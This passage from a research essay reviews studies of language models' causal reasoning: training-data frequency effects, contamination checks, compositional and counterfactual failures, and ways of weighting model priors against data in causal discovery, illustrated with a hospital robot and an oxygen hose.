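A graph from after a model's cutoff can also consist largely of relations that people have written about for years. Srivastava and colleagues say that their graphs mix established and new relations, but they score the two together. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) builds new graphs entirely from old relations. A program generates a random pattern of arrows and fills it with causes and effects from CauseNet, a database of causal statements from the web. No model can have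 memorised the resulting graph, but every relation in it may have appeared in a model's training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) takes its questions from texts published after January 2024, later than the cutoffs of the models it tests, but a new article can still describe a familiar causal relation, such as a storm bringing down power lines.

### How often the training text states a relation

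Publication dates are a crude guide to what a model's training data contains. Feng and colleagues instead counted how often causal relations appear in the training text of OLMo and BLOOM, two language models whose developers have made that text public. They searched for exact phrases of the form "A causes B" and, for OLMo, also for looser matches. They then grouped the relations by frequency and compared each group's count with the model's average score on that group.

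The models scored higher on causal relations that were mentioned more often. When they had to decide whether two variables were linked and in which direction, the rank correlation between F1 and frequency, counted by exact phrase, was 0.9 for both models. On questions about direction alone, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. The linear correlations were lower, at 0.80 for OLMo and 0.50 for BLOOM on the first task and between 0.07 and 0.61 on the direction questions, so scores don't seem to rise linearly with the number of mentions. All these correlations describe group averages, and frequency may predict a single answer much less well.

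The correlation could have another explanation, since people may write more often about relations that are easy to understand. Feng and colleagues therefore made up 100 causal relations between things with invented names, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of insertions. Because the words were new to the model, this is good evidence that repetition itself helps.

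Contradictory statements in the training data make a model less likely to affirm a causal relation. Such contradictions occur in OLMo's training text, which contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues inserted each invented relation 1,000 times and then added up to 1,000 statements that reversed or denied it. The model answered yes to the original relation less often as they added more of these statements.

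This is a problem for novel states, because few people may have written about the causal links that matter. However, a link that never appears as an exact phrase may still appear often in different wording, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find every wording of a relation. They also studied mostly everyday relations, and the two models they could examine fully are small and old.

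Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, doubt that more exposure would solve the problem. They had seven small models classify more than 18,000 sentences from medical papers as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Half the sentences came from a public training collection and half from after 2024. Qwen-7B was right 32.8% of the time, though its confidence was above 95%. The researchers conclude that such models lack a structured representation of causes. But their task tests sentence classification, which is a different skill from knowing what affects what.

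### Changing the names

Most developers keep their training text private, so instead of searching it, researchers often reword a question and see whether the answers change. For example, they could replace "Does wheel load affect the flow in an oxygen hose?" with "Does weight on a flexible tube change how much gas comes through?" A model that had only memorised a benchmark's labels should do worse on the reworded question, while one that interprets the words should do about as well. The new wording has to keep the meaning, because even a porter who has worked with oxygen hoses for years couldn't say whether X1 affects X2.

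| Change | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded names and descriptions | The benchmark's own wording | The meaning, and general knowledge about it |
| Placeholders such as X1 | All meaning | Data or causal statements in the prompt |
| Names shuffled among the variables | The match between each name and its data | The vocabulary of the subject |
| Invented words | Any earlier exposure | Whatever the researchers state about them |
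| A new graph made of known relations | Memory of the whole graph | Memory of each relation |

*Caliper* (2026) uses a program to replace each name and its grammatical variants with the same placeholder throughout, leaving words such as "causes" unchanged to preserve the logic of the question. This works for testing formal reasoning but not for testing a causal prior, which depends on the names. If a model's score collapses after the replacement, the model may have been relying on a memorised graph, or the question may no longer contain the information that anyone would need to answer it.

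Shuffling variable names is useful when the prompt also contains data. *Variable names provide priors* (2026), which deals with predicting numbers rather than causes, moves every name to the wrong column to test whether names help only when they fit their values. If the prompt contains only a list of names, shuffling them doesn't change the question.

KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, ran several checks of this kind on GPT-5.2 and found no sign that it was recalling graphs. The model drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables and may then revise it after statistical tests on data, so the scores depend on both the model and the data. The researchers work for Causify AI, which uses the method in a larger system, so they have an interest in the result.

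They first asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from each paper that had published one of their test graphs, and it produced plausible but wrong endings. They then gave it the variable descriptions and asked which paper contained the graph, and it either failed to identify a paper or named the wrong one. These results make word-for-word recall less likely, but a model could learn a graph without being able to identify its source.

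A third check used 33 variables from a simulated chemical plant. The system's F1 was 0.209 when the variables had descriptions such as "Reactor Temperature", and 0.07 when they were labelled only X1, X2 and so on. KaPatel and colleagues consider this strong evidence against recall, because the published graph also uses labels like X1 and X2. But so do many other datasets, so even a model that had memorised the graph would have been unlikely to connect the labels with this plant. The score was also low with full descriptions, so there was little success to explain.

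Their last check is more convincing. They gave six weather-station variables neutral names, reworded the descriptions and omitted the dataset's name. F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the original wording. The same changes gave scores of up to 0.88 on data from monitored computer systems, and made a noticeable difference only for a message-handling system, where F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.49 on one version of the data and from 0.42 to 0.33 on the other. GPT-5.2's performance evidently didn't depend on the benchmarks' wording. The model may still have been recalling individual facts, such as that sunshine warms the air, since rewording a description doesn't make the relation new.

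Rewording can also give away part of the answer. "Endemic_travel" is a better hint at tuberculosis than "asia", and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the disguised names and descriptions for *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, could see the correct graph when it wrote them. The researchers later had another Claude model rate how recognisable each benchmark was and how much its descriptions revealed. Neither rating was related to how much the results improved when they added data. They don't report whether the ratings predicted the language models' own scores, which would test more directly whether leaks inflated those scores.

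### A new relation in ordinary words

None of these studies directly measures how often a model is right about a relation that is new but easy to describe. To measure this, researchers could take a causal graph published after a model's training cutoff and sort its edges by how often earlier text states them. Feng and colleagues' method would make this possible for models whose training text is public.

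For now, a reasonable guess is that a model will find about half of the direct edges. GPT-4 with LLM-BFS found between 40% and 47% on the three small newer graphs. The three models in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* together found 60% on average. At 60%, the earlier calculation gives a 36% chance of finding the whole path from wheel load to bedside oxygen. On graphs with dozens of specialist variables, a model may find a far smaller share of the edges.

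The edges that a model finds usually point the right way, as 96% did in the same 26-graph study. Of the false edges, 31% were real but indirect effects, which would still give a correct warning, and another 30% linked variables that shared a common cause, like the hose's colour and the patient's oxygen.

These estimates may be too pessimistic for current frontier models, since none of these studies reports how well one does without data on a graph it can't have read. The hose's links are probably also easier to judge than the average edge in these graphs, because they are common knowledge, while even specialists disagree about the Alzheimer's graph. But a model can't learn from general reading what this particular hose carries.

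## Situations that recombine or contradict what the model has learned

The hospital robot's hose could be new to a language model in three ways. The parts could all be familiar but combined in a way that no text describes. A familiar part could work differently in this hospital than it does elsewhere. Or one part could be something nobody has written about.

| Kind of novelty | Example in the corridor | What a correct verdict requires |
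|---|---|---|
| New combination | A linen robot is about to drive over an ordinary oxygen hose | Joining links that the model already knows |
| Changed mechanism | During repairs to the wall supply, the patient's oxygen comes from an electric machine on the same circuit as a vacuum cleaner, and blocking the cleaner's hose trips the circuit | Accepting one new link and keeping the rest of what the model knows |
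| Undescribed part | The hose has a coupling that a hospital technician made last week | Information about the coupling, or some allowance for what it might do |

### Joining familiar links

A model may know that weight flattens hoses and that patients depend on piped oxygen, but it must still combine these facts. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) tests whether models can combine causal links they learned in training. The researchers invented a world so that no model could have memorised it, and gave it a known causal graph and simple true-or-false rules. They trained language models further on text describing observations of this world. The models then had to predict outcomes, draw conclusions from observations and work out the effects of interventions.

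The models learned the individual rules, and they handled shifted data if training had included some examples of it. But they did poorly at combining rules into new chains and at handling scenarios with a new structure. The paper concludes that models store local causal facts without forming an accurate causal model of the whole. If the same is true of pretraining, a model could learn both links in the oxygen path and still judge the hose safe.

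The difficulty doesn't seem to be inherent in transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) trained small transformers on a random web of invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of those facts. After many passes through the data, the networks could also draw conclusions they had never seen.

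*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on a puzzle whose prompt states every causal link. Eight people go to a party where the host hands out sweets. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven, and the others are happy if they get enough sweets or if certain other guests are happy. Xinyu's happiness can therefore make Celine happy, which can make Daphne happy, and then Yasmin. The models answered questions such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of how many sweets she got.

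The researchers used the answers to calculate the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS). For Xinyu and Yasmin, this is the chance that Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were happy, and unhappy if Xinyu were unhappy. They prove that the PNS of a chain is the product of the PNS of its links if the cause never prevents the effect, influences it only through the middle variable, and shares no hidden common causes with the other variables.

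In a made-up example, the robot's weight has a 0.8 chance of making the difference between normal and reduced flow, and reduced flow has a 0.5 chance of making the difference between a safe and a dangerous oxygen level. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for the whole path is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A model that combines links correctly should give this figure whether we ask about the whole path or multiply its answers about the two links.

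Only o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was consistent in this way. The researchers collected 1,000 estimates for the whole path from Xinyu to Yasmin from each of the other six models, and none came within 10% of the true value. After GPT-4o had seen two worked examples, multiplying its answers for shorter stretches of the chain gave a figure within 10% of the true value more than 95% of the time on average, but its estimates for the whole path were still always wrong. In its written reasoning, it sometimes left out one of a guest's causes or stopped partway along the chain.

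For a model like GPT-4o, it would be better to ask about each link and let a program find the path than to ask directly whether the robot endangers the patient. Maasch and colleagues present the puzzle as a demonstration on one toy problem, not a benchmark. Still, o1's success suggests that reasoning models can overcome this difficulty when the prompt contains all the links, although in the corridor the model also has to recall them.

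### Carrying a pattern over to new objects

Sometimes a general pattern carries over to a new situation even though the particular objects don't. A technician who has seen one valve control the oxygen to three beds might look for a shared valve on the next ward. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do something similar with simulated locks. Each lock had a door and seven levers, some of which did nothing. In one type of lock, a single lever freed three others, and pushing any one of those three unlocked the door. In the other type, any of three levers freed the same fourth lever, which unlocked the door.

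In each attempt, the models pushed two levers and then tried the door. They had 30 attempts to find all three solutions. In a second experiment, they first read the solutions to another lock of the same type, with its levers in different places. The table compares the models with people from a 2018 study.

| | Average attempts, no earlier lock | Average attempts, after an earlier lock | Change | Statistically significant? |
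|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% fewer | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% fewer | Yes |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% fewer | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 11% fewer | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 11% more | No |

No model found its first solution significantly faster after reading about another lock, whereas people's average fell from 9.0 attempts to 5.0. Gemini-3-Flash improved only from the second solution on, where its average fell from 3.3 attempts to 1.1. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models need some experience of a new situation before they can apply a pattern they already know. That would be a serious weakness in judging relevance, because the robot needs the judgement before it has tried anything.

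The comparison with people is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, however. With no earlier lock to learn from, Gemini-3-Flash found its first solution in 4.75 attempts on average, slightly fewer than people needed after practice, so it had less room to improve. People had also worked on the earlier locks themselves, while the models only read the solutions, so some of the people's improvement may have come from getting used to the task.

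Adding images to a text description made some models perform worse. GPT-5.2 needed 15.8 attempts on average with text alone and 24.1 with images added. Gemini-3-Flash did slightly worse with images, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet showed no significant change. With some models, a robot might therefore get a better judgement by sending a written description of the hose instead of a photograph, as long as the description includes the details needed to identify it.

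### Good predictions without the mechanism

One possible reason models fail to combine what they know is that they have learned rules of thumb that predict well but not the mechanism behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in a transformer trained on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The transformer learned to predict the planets' orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

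The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces accurately. The model predicted them badly, and the formula that best described its predictions was a nonsensical law of gravity. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

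Models that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also tended to track which moves were possible next rather than the full position on the board. A robot that had learned only to get down corridors might likewise treat an oxygen hose and a vacuum cleaner hose as the same thing, since it can drive over either.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) argue that the failure with planets came from the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The model therefore started training with no information about which bins were adjacent, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Without one, it could not work out the distances on which gravity depends.

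Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given a long record of past positions, their transformer learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, much as Kepler had done. When they restricted the transformer to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

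A transformer can learn a mechanism from observations, but whether it does depends on design choices that hardly affect how well it predicts familiar cases. In the planetary experiments, a transformer learned Newton's forces when it was given a very short memory, but developers give language models long ones. A language model, however, can learn about gravity from physics textbooks and doesn't have to discover it from a list of positions. These experiments are therefore more worrying for systems that learn only from their own records than for models trained on text.

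### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Now suppose that the robot's prompt includes a notice about the repairs. It says that the patient's oxygen machine shares a circuit with the vacuum cleaner, and that a blocked hose will trip the circuit. The model has to accept this link, even though vacuum cleaners don't normally affect anyone's oxygen, while still using its ordinary knowledge of wheels and hoses. If it relies on its parametric knowledge about vacuum cleaners instead, it will miss the danger. Ignoring a notice can also cause a false alarm, for example if the notice says that the hospital's oxygen hoses have steel sheaths that a wheel can't crush.

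Yamin and colleagues tested how well models combine a statement in the prompt with what they learned in training. They told GPT-4o and a reasoning model, GPT-5 (Thinking), to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about whether a given event would cause another. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the prompt adds | Example of the assumption | Example of the question | Accuracy without extra training |
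|---|---|---|---|
| A link the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| A new link | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| A link that contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain help cacti to grow? | about 50% |
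| An irrelevant link | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Reasoning helped little on the contradictory cases. GPT-5 was close to chance on them, and so was GPT-4o when the researchers asked it to think step by step. The answers sometimes followed the prompt and sometimes the model's stored knowledge.

The questions may have caused some of these errors. Someone could accept that rain makes deserts expand and still answer that too much rain is bad for cacti. The models were also asked to assume something odd, whereas the hospital's engineers would report it as a fact in their notice and explain why it is true. A model might well give such a notice more weight, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would.

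Further training helped only partly. After 160 examples, GPT-4o reached about 90% on new links but improved only slightly on contradictory ones. When Yamin and colleagues gave their small transformers similar training, the models made the opposite mistake of relying too much on the prompt. At first they often repeated whatever the prompt mentioned, and they never learned to ignore irrelevant statements, even though a third of the training examples required it. If a hospital trained its robot on a few local exceptions, the robot could start treating every notice as a warning about oxygen.

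Including such examples from the beginning worked much better, and the small transformers scored close to 100% on both relevant and irrelevant statements. Yamin and colleagues suspect that commercial models stick to their stored knowledge partly because developers train them to be factual. If so, developers might be able to reduce these misses, but the model might then be more likely to answer wrongly when given a false notice.

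### Stories told backwards

The model's input may also describe a changed mechanism in a story, such as a report of last month's accident. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on about 2,500 short stories. Each story described a chain of events and made the causal links explicit. The stories were clear enough for people to follow. Some of the researchers read 100 of them without knowing the intended chain and reconstructed it correctly 98% of the time.

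The models did well when a story presented events in causal order, and much worse when it started with the final effect and worked backwards. They tended to treat whichever event came first as the cause. Accident reports often start with the harm: "The patient's oxygen fell because the flow had dropped. The flow had dropped because a trolley was standing on the hose." A model that made this mistake could judge that the patient's oxygen affects the trolley, and miss the danger to the patient.

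The models also did badly when a story contradicted their general knowledge. In one example, a stressful job causes a woman to lose sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her happier. The story implies that the job makes her happier, but a model that relies on general knowledge about stressful jobs will answer that it doesn't. Longer stories made both problems worse, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples in the prompt solved them.

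Accuracy improved when the researchers had the model write down the whole causal graph of the story, then read the answers off the graph without consulting the model again. Accuracy on backward stories rose to match that on forward ones, and it also improved greatly on stories that contradicted general knowledge. But when the researchers gave the model both its own graph and the story, the improvement on backward stories disappeared.

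These models are from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but the remedy takes little enough compute to use anyway. The robot's software could have the model generate the graph of an accident report once, then search it for a path to bedside oxygen without giving the model the report again.

A hospital might instead have records of what happened that don't state the cause. A model can learn a statistical or causal fact from an explicit statement, such as "X is a cause of Y", or from data and case descriptions that imply it. Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, studied whether training on the second kind of material changes a model's answers to direct questions. Their experiments suggest that larger models store the two kinds of information in a partly shared way, while smaller models are less able to combine them. Training on a year of maintenance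 logs might therefore change a large model's answers about the ward's hoses, but a small model that runs on the robot itself might learn to continue the logs without changing its answers. The experiments concern two forms of the same information, so they don't show which form would have more influence on a model's answers if the logs contradicted the textbooks.

### Parts that nobody has described

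A model cannot learn from its training data what the technician's new coupling does. If the prompt includes an explanation of the coupling, the model can reason from it, but may do so less well than it would about a familiar object. When *Caliper* replaced variable names with placeholders, accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The models tested included frontier models from 2024 to 2026.

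Some of these questions are impossible to answer without the names, but CLadder's still included the causal graph and the probabilities needed to work out the answer. A fall in accuracy on CLadder therefore means that the names had been helping the models somewhat, even though they weren't necessary.

Stronger models seem to depend less on names. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on questions about two causes of one effect. Some versions of the questions replaced the variables' names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", added irrelevant text, or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way in every version. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent when it had to answer at once, but more consistent when it could think step by step first. So a larger model or more reasoning can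 help when a new part is clearly explained.

The coupling in the corridor has no explanation, but it offers more information than a random string would. The robot can see that it joins two lengths of hose, and a model can infer from this that gas or air probably passes through it. The model can't infer whether a slight knock will make the coupling shut off the flow. The only safe approach is to allow for that possibility, which is why the main finding of Dettki and colleagues matters here.

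### Causes that nobody mentioned

The questions in their study came from an earlier experiment on people. Each described two independent causes of an effect, for example in the weather or the economy, and gave the state of some of the variables. The person or model then estimated the probability of another variable on a scale from 0 to 100. The descriptions deliberately left out how strong the causes were and how common the effect was, so there was no correct number, and the answers depended on what each person or model assumed.

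To measure those assumptions, Dettki and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers. Suppose the effect is a fall in the patient's oxygen, and the two causes are a squeezed hose and a closed valve. When both causes are present, the formula is

P(oxygen falls) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

If a cause is absent, its factor drops out. The strengths of the two causes are m₁ and m₂, and b is the *leak*, the chance that the oxygen falls from an unstated cause. The researchers subtract b from the average of m₁ and m₂ to get an index from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the stated causes nearly always produce the effect and almost nothing else does.

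Most of the models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1. The students allowed more for causes that the description did not mention. The next table illustrates this difference with invented values.

| | Index | Neither cause present | One cause present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge (m₁ = m₂ = 0.95, b = 0.01) | 0.94 | 1% | 95% | nearly 100% |
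| Open-minded judge (m₁ = m₂ = 0.75, b = 0.15) | 0.60 | 15% | 79% | 95% |

If the robot stops whenever the risk is above 5%, either judge would stop it from squeezing a hose. They disagree when neither of the stated causes is present, such as when the robot is about to knock against a strange coupling. The open-minded judge would stop it, but the strict judge would let it continue. If the coupling turns out to shut off the flow, the strict judge will have made a miss because it treated the list of causes as complete.

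A well-meaning hospital could cause this. Its safety staff might give the model a list of everything known to interrupt a patient's oxygen, and a model that follows stated rules closely could treat anything missing from the list as harmless.

A bigger leak isn't a good solution by itself because it adds the same background risk to everything the robot meets. The open-minded judge above would stop for a dropped sock as readily as for the coupling. The robot needs a model that can tell which unfamiliar things might plausibly be unmentioned causes. The experiment didn't test for this, and it covered only cases where two causes lead to a single effect.

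The models may still be able to consider other causes. Dettki and colleagues point out that their prompts didn't say whether to take unmentioned causes into account, so the models may have read the description as complete. If so, stating in the prompt that the list of hazards is incomplete might help. Step-by-step reasoning is less promising. It made a few models that had scored below the students stricter, and it left most of the strict models unchanged or only slightly less strict.

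Strictness also has advantages. If a patient's oxygen has fallen and the valve turns out to be closed, there is less reason to suspect a squeezed hose. People adjust too little for this kind of evidence. In the study, learning about one cause changed the students' estimate of the other by only about 10 percentage points. Most of the models adjusted more, and they were less likely than the students to mistakenly treat one cause as evidence for another when the description said the two were independent. A model may therefore be better than a porter at working out which known cause has cut off the oxygen, but worse at suspecting a cause that isn't on the list.

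## Weighing a model's causal prior against data

A hospital with records of what happens on its wards can weigh them against a language model's guesses about what affects what. Causal discovery algorithms use such records to infer causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The model's guess about an arrow can be added as a hard constraint, which requires or forbids the arrow regardless of the data, or as a soft prior, which makes the arrow more or less likely at the start but can be outweighed by the data.

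The difference matters when the model is wrong, because wrongly requiring a causal arrow can cause the same false alarm indefinitely, and wrongly forbidding one can hide a real danger for just as long.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on new data. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

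P(edge | data) / P(no edge | data) = [P(edge) / P(no edge)] × [P(data | edge) / P(data | no edge)]

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the data are if the edge exists than if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a vacuum cleaner's suction directly affects a patient's oxygen. The prior odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The ward's monitors then record many hours with the cleaner on and off, and these readings are ten times as probable if there is no direct effect as if there is one. The new odds are 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

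That calculation uses the model's stated 0.8 without correction, but Kumar and colleagues found that models often assign high confidence to false edges. If answers stated at 0.8 are right only 40% of the time, the prior odds should be 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The same readings then lower the probability to about 0.06. Using 0.8 makes the prior odds six times too high, so the hospital needs evidence six times as strong to reach the same conclusion.

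A robot that stops whenever the risk is above 5% would stop for the vacuum cleaner in both cases. A second, independent set of equally strong readings would lower 0.29 to about 0.04 and 0.06 to below 0.01, so the false alarms would end either way. But if the hospital had entered the model's answer as a hard constraint, the edge would have a probability of 1 and infinite odds. Dividing infinite odds by any finite number leaves them infinite, so the robot would keep stopping for vacuum cleaners however many readings it took. Similarly, a forbidden edge has odds of zero, which would stay at zero even if the patient's oxygen fell every time the cleaner's hose jammed.

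### Keeping every edge the model proposes

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a common way to infer a causal graph from data:

1. It starts with a link between every pair of variables.
2. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, or if they become independent once the values of some other variables are known.
3. It turns the remaining links into arrows where it can. It starts with patterns that fit only one arrangement, such as two independent causes of a single effect, and works outwards from there.

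Srivastava and colleagues combined this algorithm with the graph that GPT-4 produced through LLM-BFS. The algorithm treats GPT-4's graph as a hard constraint, although they call it a prior. It keeps each of the graph's edges even when the data show that the two variables are independent, and it adopts the directions of GPT-4's arrows before working out the others. The table shows F1 scores on data with non-linear effects, obtained with an independence test designed for linear ones.

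| Graph | PC alone | GPT-4 alone | PC with GPT-4's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Respiratory | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sweden Transport | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 Complications | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The paper's introduction gives the Alzheimer's score as 0.67, and a test that can also detect non-linear dependence raised it to 0.73. The scores in the table are consistent with PC alone finding 10 of the 19 real edges and 10 false ones, GPT-4 alone finding 9 real and 4 false, and the two together finding 15 real and 11 false. The data and the model evidently supplied different edges, so combining them reduced misses. It also added false edges, and the algorithm had no way to remove those that came from GPT-4.

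On the COVID-19 Respiratory graph, PC alone found only one of the 20 real edges and GPT-4 found nine, but the combination found 16. GPT-4's arrows probably helped PC work out the direction of links it had detected but couldn't orient. This is the best argument for using a causal prior even when data are available, since data often leave directions open. However, the experiment was favourable because, where the original data were unavailable, Srivastava and colleagues simulated them from the experts' graphs. Those simulated data had none of the hidden causes or faulty measurements that data from a real ward would have. The combination also did no better on the 63-variable graph than always answering yes.

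### Treating silence as "no edge"

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the algorithm which edges don't exist. When they gave it the experts' list of impossible edges for the bus graph, precision rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and recall stayed at 0.70, so reliable "no edge" claims removed false edges without making the algorithm miss more true ones.

There was no such list for the Alzheimer's graph, so they took pairs that GPT-4 had not linked and forced the algorithm to leave them unlinked. In these runs, the combined method had a recall of 0.70 without any of these "no edge" claims. Recall fell to 0.61 with a randomly chosen quarter of them, 0.55 with half, and 0.47 with all of them, which produced GPT-4's own graph. F1 also fell, from 0.62 to 0.56.

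These claims were based only on what GPT-4 did not mention, and asking it about each pair directly might give better ones. But a system that takes a model's failure to mention a danger as proof of safety would rule out some dangers that its own data could have revealed.

In a last variation, the researchers tried using the data to prune the finished graph. Removing a quarter of the edges from the Alzheimer's graph lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.53. The paper describes sorting the edges by ascending p-value and removing those at the top. Read literally, that removes the edges with the strongest statistical support, which would explain the drop. The result is therefore weak evidence that data can't weed out a model's mistakes.

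### Learning how far to trust the prior

A soft prior needs a weight, and the right weight depends on how reliable the model is on the subject. Shan and Zhou (2026), in *PRCD-MAP*, propose estimating this weight from the data. Their method, which is for measurements taken repeatedly over time, gives each possible edge a strength and penalises strength, so it keeps an edge only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty. The prior lowers the penalty for likely edges and raises it for unlikely ones.

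The parameter τ (tau) sets how much the prior counts. The method raises the stated odds to the power τ, converts the result back into a probability P, and multiplies the normal penalty by 1.5 − P, within fixed limits. The table shows this calculation for one edge that is likely under the prior and one that is unlikely.

| Trust (τ) | Stated 0.8: adjusted probability | Stated 0.8: penalty multiplied by | Stated 0.05: adjusted probability | Stated 0.05: penalty multiplied by |
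|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 0 (none) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At zero trust, every edge gets the normal penalty, as if there were no prior. Even at full trust, the penalty on an unlikely edge is less than 1.5 times the normal penalty, so strong data can still establish the edge.

The method alternates between estimating the edges and adjusting the trust placed in the prior. Trust rises if the edges that look strong in the data are mostly ones the prior rated as likely, and falls otherwise. A small neural network sets a separate trust level for each edge, based partly on how well the prior fits the data for other edges with the same cause or effect. Trust in a model's prior could therefore rise for edges involving oxygen equipment while falling for those involving lifts.

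Trust can fall to almost zero but can't become negative, so this method can learn to ignore a misleading model but not to favor the opposite of its answers. In the vacuum cleaner example, answers stated at 0.8 were right only 40% of the time, so the correct odds were below 1, but the method could lower them only to even odds.

Shan and Zhou tested the method on three sets of realistic simulated data, with priors from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They measured the chance that a real edge ranks above a false one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. The last column shows the result with a prior made from the correct graph.

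| Data | No prior | Language models' prior | Prior from the correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality (36 variables) | 0.626 | 0.693 | 0.703 |
| Medical (20 variables) | 0.494 | 0.583 | 0.587 |
| Traffic (20 variables, names hidden) | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.686 |

The traffic variables had numbers instead of names, so the language models had nothing to base a judgement on. Trust in their prior dropped to its minimum, and the score was about the same as with no prior. A hospital would want the same behaviour if a model were guessing about equipment it couldn't identify.

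The gains on the other two sets are less impressive than they look. On air quality, the score's standard deviation between runs was 0.060, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.067. Shan and Zhou attribute only 0.025 of that gain to the content of the language models' answers, and the rest to the way the method handles priors. On the medical data, even a prior made from the correct graph scored only 0.587, so the scores there mostly reflect how hard the data were to learn from.

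Their tests with artificial priors compare hard and soft treatment more directly. When each entry in the prior was right with probability 0.6, replacing the soft prior with a hard constraint lowered the score by 0.156 on one kind of simulated data and by 0.280 on another. Learned trust scored 0.066 higher than full trust when entries were right with probability 0.4, but no higher when the probability was 0.9. Hard constraints can compete only if the prior is nearly perfect, and the error rates measured for language models are far too high for that.

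### Claims that data can partly overrule

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* uses a form of automated argument to settle conflicts between a model and data. Its program treats possible arrows and the results of independence tests as assumptions, and applies rules about which of them can be true together. If they can't all be true, it drops the least credible test results until the rest fit at least one causal graph.

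In the paper's example, education and race both influence a person's occupation. One test correctly finds that education and race are independent. Another wrongly finds that they are still independent among people with the same occupation. Within that group they should be related, just as the closed valve and the squeezed hose are once we know a patient's oxygen has fallen. The standard algorithm uses both results and fails to recover the graph, while the argumentation program discards the false one and succeeds.

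The researchers ask a language model five times which arrows must exist in the causal graph and which cannot, and keep only the claims it makes all five times. They count a required arrow only if the data have already linked the two variables, so the model can settle the direction of a link but can't create one.

The paper calls the model's claims defeasible, meaning that other evidence can defeat them, but this is only partly true of the current version. The data can defeat a required arrow by removing the link. Once the program accepts a claim about direction, however, it treats that claim as a hard fact. If the claim conflicts with the test results, the program drops test results until the conflict disappears. The researchers leave it to future work to give the model's claims a weight that could be compared with the strength of the tests.

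They tested the method on 54 graphs they had assembled at random from known causal relations, with 5,000 simulated observations each time. The table gives average F1 scores, with Gemini 2.5 Flash supplying the claims.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (LLM-BFS) | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| A version of PC, data only | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
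| The same, with the model's claims as hard constraints | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Argumentation, data only | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Argumentation, with the model's claims | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

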